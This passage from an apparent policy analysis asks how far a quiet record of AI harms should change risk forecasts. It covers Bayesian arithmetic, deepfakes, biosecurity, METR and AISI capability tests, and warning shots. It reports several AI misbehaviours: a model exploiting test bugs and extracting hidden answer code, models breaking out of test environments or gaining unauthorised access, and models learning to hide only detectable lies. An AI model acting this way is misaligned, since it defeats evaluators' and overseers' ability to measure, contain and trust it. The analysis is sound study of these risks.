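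People still have to decide what to do before anyone has run a comparison. Quiggin's idea of fixing on failure is useful here because he limited it, exempting systems that must never stop. It works best when failures are small, visible and easy to undo. A fake video of a candidate often meets those conditions, since the candidate can answer it and the platform can take it down. The screening fault in the British hospitals did not, because the wrong results looked like right ones. An engineered virus would be worse still, and an open model that had helped to make one could not be withdrawn. For harms like these, the decision has to rest on tests of what models can do, and the lack of attacks so far should count for little on either side.

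## How much a quiet record should change a forecast

The lack of a deepfake that decided an election should change a forecast more than the lack of AI-made pathogens, which should change it little. Calculating how much more takes simple arithmetic and three estimates: how likely it seemed before the quiet period that the danger was high, how likely a quiet period is if the danger is high, and how likely one is if the danger is low.

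### Updating when nothing happens

Someone who thinks two explanations are equally likely has odds of 1 to 1 between them. Someone who gives the first a 75% chance and the second 25% has odds of 3 to 1. New evidence changes the odds according to Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. If rain always wets the pavement and street cleaners wet it on a quarter of dry nights, a wet pavement in the morning multiplies the odds that it rained by four.

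The evidence in a quiet record is that the predicted harm did not happen. If the hazard rate stays at *h* a year and one year's outcome does not affect the next, the chance of *T* quiet years in a row is (1 − *h*)^*T*.

Suppose, for illustration, that an official in 2023 thinks it equally likely that some AI disaster has a yearly hazard of 10% or 0.1%. Three years then pass without the disaster. The probability of this is 0.9³, or 72.9%, under the higher hazard and 0.999³, or 99.7%, under the lower one. The likelihood ratio is 0.729 ÷ 0.997, or about 0.73, so even odds become 0.73 to 1. The official's probability for the higher hazard falls from 50% to 0.73 ÷ 1.73, or 42%, a drop of only eight points even though that hazard is a hundred times the lower one.

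The same calculation gives very different answers for larger hazards or more chances:

| Higher hazard, against a rival of 0.1% | Quiet record | Belief in the higher hazard, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 3 years | 42% |
| 50% a year | 3 years | 11% |
| 10% per election | 60 elections | 0.2% |

Elections are informative because there are many of them. Someone who gave each national vote a 10% chance of being decided by a last-minute fake should have expected about six such cases in 60 votes, and a less than 0.2% chance of seeing none.

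When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the Challenger accident, he found NASA making the opposite mistake, reading too much into a short run of successes. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before the accident. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely should still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance after those flights. Feynman compared relying on past successes to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next".

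He also objected that the record was not really quiet, because hot gas had eroded the rubber seals on earlier flights, which the designers had never intended. NASA counted those flights as successes because the seals had held. An official who asks only whether a disaster occurred also ignores relevant evidence, such as state hackers' failed attempts or the scientists whose accounts Anthropic closed.

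### The largest danger a quiet record allows

Another method finds the largest hazard under which the quiet record would still be plausible, without choosing two rival hazards in advance. Statisticians usually set the limit at a 5% chance of such a record, which means solving (1 − *h*)^*T* = 0.05.

After three years without a disaster, the 95% upper limit on its yearly probability is 63%, so a disaster with a 60% chance of happening each year would still be compatible with the record. Ruling out a yearly chance of 10% by the same standard would take 29 quiet years. After 60 quiet elections, the limit is just under 5% per election.

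Doctors use a shortcut to estimate the risk of a complication they have not yet seen. If it has not occurred in *n* patients, and *n* is above 30, the largest plausible risk is about 3 ÷ *n* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*). A surgeon who has done 60 operations without the complication can say that the risk is probably below 5%.

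People who want to raise the alarm can misuse this limit, because "we cannot exclude 63%" does not mean that 63% is likely. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such limits, for example by multiplying the upper limits for each step of an attack.

Starting with no opinion does not solve the problem either, because there are several ways to express having no opinion, and they give different forecasts. Laplace treated every yearly chance of disaster from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After three quiet years, his rule gives a 20% chance of disaster in the fourth. Two other standard starting points, the Jeffreys and Haldane priors, give 12.5% and zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends using whatever is already known about the risk, and holds that it is "better to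 be candid than conservative". For AI disasters, this means the forecast depends mostly on the starting estimate, and a few quiet years cannot settle a disagreement between people whose starting estimates were far apart.

### Sixty elections may be fewer than sixty tests

The election calculation treats each vote as a separate test, but the 2024 votes took place within months of one another, with the same tools for making fakes and the same few social networks spreading them. If that year's fakes were not good enough, they would have failed everywhere at once. If the 60 votes provided only as much information as 20 separate ones, the probability of the 10% hazard would fall to 11%, not 0.2%, and the upper limit would be 14% instead of 5%.

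Unseen harms weaken the evidence further. If observers would notice only one successful fake in five, a hazard of 10% looks like 2%, and 60 apparently quiet votes leave belief in the 10% hazard at 23%. One in five is too low for a national election in a rich country with many fact-checkers. It may be about right for a mayoral race fought through private messages, but nobody has measured it.

### Dangers that begin at a threshold

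The formula also assumes that the danger is the same in the third year as in the first. This is a poor assumption for AI, because models changed so much between 2023 and 2026.

The blogger Scott Alexander gave an example in an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). A doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning at 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that if something will happen eventually, saying it might happen now "doesn't count as a failed prediction".

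The patient did learn something from the safe doses. Suppose the doctor began with five equally likely possibilities: the drug becomes lethal somewhere below 100 mg, between 100 and 250, between 250 and 500, between 500 and 1,000, or not until above 1,000. The chance that 1,000 mg would kill was then 80%. After the patient survived 500 mg, only the last two possibilities remained, so that chance fell to 50%. But the chance that the next dose would kill had risen from 20% to 50%, so the patient should have worried more about the next dose even while worrying less about the drug overall.

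An official gives equal weight to three possibilities for the annual risk of an AI disaster: it is constant at 50%, it is almost zero, or it is almost zero until models reach some level of ability and high afterwards. Three years then pass without a disaster, with models still below that level. The probability of the constant risk falls from 33% to 6%, and the other two rise to 47% each because both made quiet years likely. The official should now be surer that the past risk was low, but the odds between the second and third possibilities, which differ only above that level of ability, have not changed.

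Two economic models of AI development in late 2026 quantify a rising danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI. It counts no risk before an AI can fully automate software engineering. Gan sums the monthly hazards to get a cumulative hazard *H*, and the chance of no catastrophe is *e*^(−*H*). A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39.

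*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same total and puts three quarters of it in the last three months of the period. On those figures, there would be a 71% chance of reaching the last three months without a catastrophe, and then a 65% chance of one during them. The three-quarters share is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and has not been measured. The calculation shows only that it is coherent to expect a long quiet period followed by great danger.

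The threshold argument is easy to abuse, because if AI systems pass the predicted threshold without incident, the forecaster can always say that the real one is higher. The argument deserves weight only if the forecaster names the threshold beforehand and says how large the hazard is above it.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists gave a median estimate of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

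So for these experts the dangerous period began in spring 2025. If the hazard then was 1.5% a year, the chance of no such epidemic by the end of 2026 was still about 97.5%. Someone who thought 0.3% and 1.5% equally likely should have lowered their belief in the 1.5% figure only from 50% to 49.5%, and it would take around 180 years without such an epidemic to lower it to 10%. The experts may well have chosen the wrong threshold, since novices with models of that generation did no better at the core laboratory tasks in Active Site's trial than novices without them. The absence of epidemics could not have revealed this.

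*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds that sudden jumps in technology are rare, judges the evidence for roughly continuous AI progress "relatively robust", and expects crossing thresholds to have little effect. That is a good reason to doubt that models will suddenly become dangerous, but harm can rise steeply even when ability rises smoothly. If an attack needs three steps and the attacker has a 30% chance at each, the whole attack works 2.7% of the time. If each chance rises to 60%, it works 21.6% of the time, eight times as often.

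### Doubting the danger and doubting the forecaster

When a predicted harm stays away, people can lower their estimate of the harm, their trust in the person who predicted it, or both.

How much trust a forecaster should lose depends on how confident the forecast was. Suppose three people gave probabilities of 95%, 20% and 1% that a disaster would occur by the end of 2025, and it did not occur. The likelihood ratio between the 20% and 1% forecasters is 0.80 ÷ 0.99, or 0.81, so the 20% forecaster loses a little credibility relative to the 1% forecaster. The ratio between the 95% and 1% forecasters is about 0.05, so the 95% forecaster loses nearly all credibility relative to the 1% forecaster. Newspapers that dropped Matt Clifford's caveats in 2023 made a forecast something like the 20% one look to readers something like the 95% one.

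A forecaster who is wrong about one step leading to a harm can also still give a useful estimate of the overall risk. The people who overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory trial cut their estimate of outbreak risk by only about a third when they learned the result. Among the 15 people whose forecasts about the trial had been most accurate, Parry and colleagues found that the median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18% before learning the result and 0.10% afterwards. These forecasters were somewhat less worried than the rest, but the group was small and its estimates varied widely.

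The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual experts and superforecasters in the 2022 existential risk tournament did no better on the first questions to resolve than a simple rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. Someone who always predicts that nothing will happen builds an excellent record this way, but that record is almost no reason to trust them about whether a rare, serious event will happen.

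A better test is to check the smaller things that a worried forecaster predicted would come first. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress explodes. One of its contributors wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the lead author's median date for the explosion had already slipped to 2028, and that readers might treat the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one. The group therefore forecast a quiet 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), it checked its numerical predictions for that year and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Readers should trust its dates less and expect two years of the scenario to take about three. The forecasters graded themselves, but they had at least published numbers that others could check.

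Other people's false alarms are even weaker evidence. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that the number of technological apocalypses people have expected suggests a common pattern, but grants that each prediction must be judged on its own reasoning. A fair count of such scares could lower someone's prior odds, but a few chosen cases, such as Ted Cruz's typewriter example, could not.

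A hand-picked false alarm should barely change a forecast, because people can find one whether or not AI is dangerous. In Bayes' rule, its likelihood ratio is about one. Alexander made a similar point on Astral Codex Ten about people who cite old fears of coffee. He applied the same test to a favourite story on his own side, about a physicist who dismissed nuclear chain reactions a day before a colleague worked out how to make one, and doubted its value.

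### Sixty years without runaway AI

Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis made the most explicit attempt to draw a conclusion from a quiet record. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November, El Louadi (2025) challenged *AI 2027* and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both rely on the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. El Louadi found "exactly zero instances" of this in sixty years and wrote that the record "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about near-term catastrophe.

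El Louadi updates in the right direction but does not calculate how large the update should be. The paper gives no prior and no estimate of how likely a quiet record would be if the warnings were correct. For *AI 2027* that likelihood is close to 100%, because the scenario puts the intelligence explosion in 2027 or later. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, and the quiet record up to November 2025 is hardly evidence against the forecast.

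The best reply to the argument from sixty years is Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy that predates the argument. Davidson asked what someone should believe about artificial general intelligence if they knew only how much effort had gone into it and that it had not yet arrived. Davidson counted each year since the field began in 1956 as a failed attempt. Laplace's rule then gives a 20% chance of success by 2036, but it relies on an absurd assumption of a 50% chance in the first year.

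Davidson preferred to start at about 1 in 300 a year. In his framework, 65 years of failure lower that only to about 1 in 365, because someone who expected a long wait has little reason to revise their estimate. This gives a 4% chance by 2036. After combining several versions of the framework, his central estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He concluded that the failure so far was "not strong evidence" of a low chance by 2036. To get a figure much below 5%, someone would have needed to believe in 1956 that the task would take centuries.

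Years may also be the wrong unit to count. Davidson tried counting growth in research effort or computing power instead. This raised the estimate by a factor of two to four, because those inputs were growing so fast that many "attempts" would fall in the next few years. On that view, most of El Louadi's sixty years contained very few attempts.

A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a summary of Davidson's framework, called the method "useless" because nobody can say what the first trial was or give it a sensible probability. The complaint has some force, since the 1-in-300 figure is a judgment. But it applies at least as much to El Louadi's argument, because sixty quiet years are evidence only if those years were trials of some kind.

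El Louadi gives two good reasons to think that no intelligence explosion had begun, and both are stronger evidence than the passage of time. Human researchers conceived every major design advance from 2023 to 2025, and research spending rose steeply, whereas self-improvement should have made progress cheaper.

Two of the paper's charts support much less than the paper claims. El Louadi computed the smooth line of progress in one chart by applying a smooth formula to the growth in computing power, so the line could hardly have shown a sudden bend. The other chart shows yearly gains on a test called MMLU shrinking from 16.1 points to 3.6, but scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach that limit.

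El Louadi conceded that the data to 2025 do not rule out later acceleration. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). People still directed the work, so this was not runaway improvement, but El Louadi's observations about 2025 can no longer be assumed to describe the present.

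### How far officials should have moved

By early 2025, officials should have become much less worried about a last-minute deepfake deciding a national election. Someone who had put the chance at 10% per election should have lowered it to a few per cent for large, closely watched countries. Because some of the elections were not independent tests, an upper limit of around 14% is better justified than 5%. The 2024 elections also become a poorer guide each year as deepfake tools get cheaper and better.

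The absence of a biological attack justified almost no change to forecasts of one. The laboratory trial justified some change, and the forecasters' cut of about a third is reasonable. But the trial's result came out in 2026, a year after Washington dropped its reporting rules.

Each open-weight model release starts its own record. The nearly four quiet years since LLaMA leaked can, by themselves, rule out only a yearly risk of harm above about 53%. Officials had a better reason to stop worrying about LLaMA because it could do so little. Neither reason applies to a model released last month, and there was never a quiet record for sexual images.

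In February 2025 the known cases of AI-assisted hacking were still minor, which gave officials grounds to lower their forecasts slightly and temporarily. They should have reversed that reduction when Anthropic disclosed the Chinese campaign that November, without waiting for the rise in attacks the following autumn. They had further reason not to wait in April 2026, when Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that a model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

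The quiet years should have barely changed forecasts of loss of control over AI. No well-known forecaster had predicted that it would happen by 2025, and most people who feared it expected the danger to come from systems that did not yet exist. If an official in 2023 had put the risk at 1% over ten years, spread evenly, two quiet years would have left about 0.8% for the remaining eight, because a fifth of the time had passed. If most of the risk lay in the later years, the figure would still have been close to 1%.

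## Rising capability measures against a quiet harm record

Few AI harms were recorded in 2024 and 2025, while AI models' test scores rose fast. Officials could reasonably take comfort from the low number of victims or worry about the test results. By late 2026, enough had happened in hacking and elections to ask which measure had been the better guide to the risks.

### What the tests showed

The evaluation group METR measures how long a task a model can handle. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times paid, skilled professionals on many of the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates it would succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has roughly an even chance of completing a job that takes a person two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the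 model usually finishes such a job several times faster than the person.

METR measures a model's time horizon by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, the horizon was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet by early 2025, and nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3 soon after. It doubled about every seven months over that period. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements for METR in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could by then complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

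In biology, the best-known result came from the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025. Its questions cover practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment has failed. Virologists with internet access got about 22% of the questions in their own specialities right. OpenAI's o3 got about 44% right and outscored 94% of the virologists.

Companies acted on biology results like these that year. Several had published policies that set levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards required at each. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against help with biological and similar weapons because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for them, though it had not established that it had. OpenAI did much the same in July for its ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a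 novice cause severe biological harm. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applied the "High" level in both biology and cybersecurity to all three models in a new family, including the cheapest.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking on simulated computer networks. These are its main results from 2026:

| When | Model | Simulated network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
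| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company | 3 of 10 |
| May | A newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | A newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy, a network with stronger security | 12 of 12 |

The April figure comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the May figures come from Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No model had finished either network before. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. In early 2024, the best models could barely complete the beginner tasks.

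AISI planted no way into Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra took about five hours, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), and the median run cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI still thought the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, the level above "High".

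### Why harm can lag behind ability

A capability test measures what a model can do when a competent person asks it to. For that capability to cause harm, someone has to intend it, get access to the model, learn to use it and find a victim whose defences fail.

Criminals who already make money from stolen passwords have little reason to change their methods until new ones are clearly cheaper, so harm can lag behind capability. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and started a programme worth more than $100 million to help organisations repair important software first. About five months later, an open-weight model could reportedly build complete exploits as well as Mythos Preview, and attacks with AI tools began to rise at around the same time. This is one case, and some of those attackers were using resold access to closed models, so the match in timing could be partly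 chance. But it suggests that tests of the best closed models may give officials months of notice, and perhaps not years.

The delay also gives defenders time to act. If a test shows in April that a model can exploit unpatched machines, a hospital can patch its machines by August. The absence of an attack in September would then be weak evidence about whether the April warning was right.

### How an indicator can mislead

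A model with a measured horizon of a working week cannot necessarily do every week-long job. METR (2026) stresses that horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to read a computer screen by sight, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

The tasks in METR's main set also have answers that a computer can check, unlike most work. In its November update, METR tried two tasks that depend more on judgement. Models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful, and graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work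 of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of the six lead its index of AI capabilities.

Models can also cheat. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting bugs in the test more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success.

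These problems mostly make a model look more able than it is, but others hide ability. METR warned in May 2026 that its set of tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours, because it had too few long tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, so that test cannot show further improvement. METR's measure is also imprecise well within its range. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

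METR considers the long trend much more reliable than the figure for any one model. The trend suits policymakers reasonably well, since they mostly need to know whether a danger is two years away or ten.

### Todd's review of the forecasts

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, published *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own misses, and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

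| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
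| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: nothing large yet | Nothing large yet, in Todd's judgement |

In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

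The last row of the table differs from the others because forecasters underestimated AI's abilities but were right about its economic effects. The gap between the two was therefore wider than they had expected. Someone who had predicted the test scores perfectly but assumed that the economy would keep pace would have overestimated the economic effects. Todd's review did not cover predictions of misuse, and growth and jobs are poor stand-ins for it because one person can misuse a model long before most firms have worked out how to use it.

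Forecasts also underestimated AI's hacking ability. Epoch AI checked a set of predictions for 2025 and found that the median was close to the actual results on most tests, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges.

### Hacking and elections compared

Hacking tests gave notice of the general rise in attacks before the official announcement did. Mythos Preview completed AISI's small-network test in April 2026. The rise began in about September, and the National Cyber Security Centre announced it on 24 November. A government that acted in April had roughly five months to prepare before the rise, which had already begun by the time of the official confirmation.

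The tests were a worse guide to the first serious case. Anthropic detected the Chinese campaign in September 2025, seven months before any model could complete a simulated attack alone. Even Claude Opus 4.6, a later model than the one the hackers used, averaged only 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. The hackers did not need a model that could do everything, because people chose the targets and made the main decisions. A test of a model working alone will miss this kind of danger, though officials who were not waiting for a complete success could still have anticipated it from the rise in partial scores.

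Sceptics at the time argued that the April warning was exaggerated, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence that June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but less clear practical gains in finding them. The autumn's attacks relied mostly on known flaws, so attackers mainly needed to exploit flaws rather than find them, and that ability had clearly improved.

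For elections, by contrast, there was no agreed test of whether AI could swing a vote. Demonstrations accurately showed that anyone could copy a politician's voice or face, and the fake Biden call cost $1. But an official who took this as a forecast that fakes would decide elections would have greatly overestimated the harm, because making a fake was never the hard part of changing an election's result.

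The same ability predicted another harm very well. Sexual deepfakes spread quickly once people could make realistic pictures of anyone, because the picture itself does the damage even if it persuades nobody. How far to trust a capability test as an indicator of harm therefore depends on how many of the steps leading to that harm it covers.

| Harm | What the tests or demonstrations covered | What they left out | What followed |
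|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Making the picture | Almost nothing | Widespread harm |
| Hacking | Getting through a network | Live defenders, choosing victims, using what was stolen | A rise in attacks within months |
| Election deepfakes | Making the fake | Reaching undecided voters and persuading them | No national result known to have turned on one |
| Biological attacks | Answering difficult questions | Laboratory work and materials | No known attack |

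Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and a test's omissions are easier to see once the outcome is known. In the biology row, the 2025 laboratory trial suggests that the virology test overstated how much models could help novices. The trial did not include trained scientists, who can already do much of what the test leaves out, so its result may not apply to them.

### How much evidence a rule needs

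Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think officials should hesitate to act on predictions of severe AI risk. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, they call estimates of the probability of disaster from AGI meaningless, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restated their broader thesis that AI's effects will spread as fast as people and institutions adopt it. They compare AI to electricity, whose effects were large but took decades. If they are right, officials will have time after a jump in test scores to watch what happens and respond.

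In 2024 seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. They reasoned that a burdensome rule based on a wrong guess does harm of its own and is hard to repeal. A ban on convincing voice cloning in 2023, for example, would have taken a useful tool from people who have lost their voices, and would have changed few if any election results.

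Casper and colleagues replied that this standard can postpone action forever, because much of the evidence will never appear on its own. Companies choose what to disclose and often have reasons to withhold the evidence that governments are waiting for. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what went wrong. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers they notice, since the documents could be used against them in court.

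In their second argument, Casper and colleagues compare a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing California's SB 1047 with testimony from the 1965 tobacco debate and a 1990 paper against climate action. The three are hard to tell apart. They also found that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that the article did not list. Both points are reasons to check who is asking for more evidence, but neither shows that the request is wrong. The tobacco companies were disputing harm that had already killed many people, whereas people who doubted in 2024 that AI would help make weapons were disputing a prediction.

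In their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, such as a ban on releasing a certain model. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, report incidents or publish risk assessments. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can justify delaying substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these cost less and produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine fully in place, while Britain and the United States each had one, a government AI institute.

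The two sides are closer on this than their papers' titles suggest. *A Path* reserved its high standard of evidence for burdensome commitments. It also called for testing and incident reporting, though without saying what regulators should do about either. Much of what Washington dropped in January 2025, such as the duty to report test results, imposed little burden, so a high standard of evidence for burdensome rules does little to justify dropping it.

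Governments considering costly rules still face the International AI Safety Report's "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and acting too late. AISI's results show how little time they can have. Eight months passed between the first success on its small network and the first success on its hardest one, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law.

Legislators could shorten the delay by deciding on a response before the evidence arrives. For example, they could require a developer to put certain safeguards in place before releasing any model that completes a specified simulated attack in half its attempts. Such a rule would place almost no burden on developers if models never gained that ability, which should appeal to people who doubt the danger, and it would take effect without a new political argument if they did. The companies' own thresholds already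 work this way, but each company writes its own, applies them to itself and can change them.

A legal version would need tests that stay reliable when money depends on the result. METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated cheating, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account of the test before publication. Legislators would also have to decide what to do when a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, as Anthropic could not in 2025. If that counts as crossing it, some safeguards will turn out to have been unnecessary, and some will hinder biologists with legitimate questions. If it doesn't, the rule will again apply only after there is proof.

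## Waiting for a warning shot

Governments that distrust test results can wait for an accident instead, hoping that dangerous AI will do limited harm first and that people will then act before anything worse happens.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, defines warning shots as cases in which fairly weak AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended, and people notice and correct them. A system might lie, break out of a contained environment, get access to resources without permission, or tamper with its reward signal. The definition excludes people misusing AI. Carlsmith thought warning shots "should get us very worried", and he wanted them to come early, while systems are easy to control and researchers have time to study them.

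Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who expressed a version of this hope in 2020. Garfinkel expected that if AI improved gradually, people would notice a serious fault well before it became catastrophic and would presumably stop building systems that kept failing. Carlsmith thought relying on this was overoptimistic.

### The reasoning behind the wait

Politicians who are content to wait rarely spell out why, but their reasoning would have to go roughly like this:

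1. Dangerous AI does small harm before it does great harm.
2. Outsiders hear of the small harm and recognise it as a warning.
3. They have heard of none so far, so a disaster is not close.
4. After the first warning there will be time to act.

Hacking with AI has roughly followed the expected order. State hackers used AI for translation and research in 2024, a largely automated campaign followed in 2025, and attacks rose generally in autumn 2026. An engineered virus might not follow this pattern, because a failed attempt could pass unnoticed and a successful one could spread worldwide.

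Carlsmith expected warnings from AI systems that misbehave on their own to become rarer as the systems improved, whether or not they became safer. A more capable system can better predict which misbehaviour people will catch. Superficial repairs add to the problem, because a model penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies its developers would detect. A fall in incidents would then look like progress.

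Outsiders also hear little about what happens inside AI companies. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that models had broken out of test environments before. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a copy of its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access. The company found out when the model emailed a researcher who was out at lunch.

A lack of reported near misses is more reassuring when outsiders would be likely to hear of them. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% and near misses are fifty times as common, so there is about one a year. If outsiders hear of every near miss, there is only about a 5% chance of three years without a report, so such a period would be good evidence that the danger is smaller than assumed. If they hear of one in ten, the chance rises to 74%, and three years without a report would be weak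 evidence.

Even a clear warning helps only if people can respond faster than the danger grows. In his essay written before the events of July 2026, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Carlsmith acknowledged that some decisions, such as recalling a product, can be quick. But the EU's AI Act took more than three years, and if AI begins to automate AI research, a catastrophe could follow a warning much sooner than that.

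### Reasons to expect little change

Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) that Covid had already tested how governments respond to a warning shot. After Covid, he had urged people who worried about AI to practise on pandemic policy, but by his account the campaigners achieved "approximately nothing". Few people profit from gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, and a pandemic had just killed tens of millions. If governments could not agree to ban the research even then, he reasoned, they would not coordinate on AI, where far more money is at stake.

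Readers replied with cases in which governments had acted, including the 9/11 attacks, Y2K and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure weapons in the former Soviet Union. One argued that the response depends on things like whether the harm is sudden, whether it affects decision-makers personally and whether they have an option ready. Soares may also have judged too early, since in May 2025 Donald Trump ordered agencies to stop funding some gain-of-function research and to suspend more of it. But that was five years after the pandemic began, and AI changes a great deal in that time.

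Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a warning would not slow developers who are racing each other. In Tan's model, two developers compete to release a very powerful AI, and a catastrophe would hurt both, whoever caused it.

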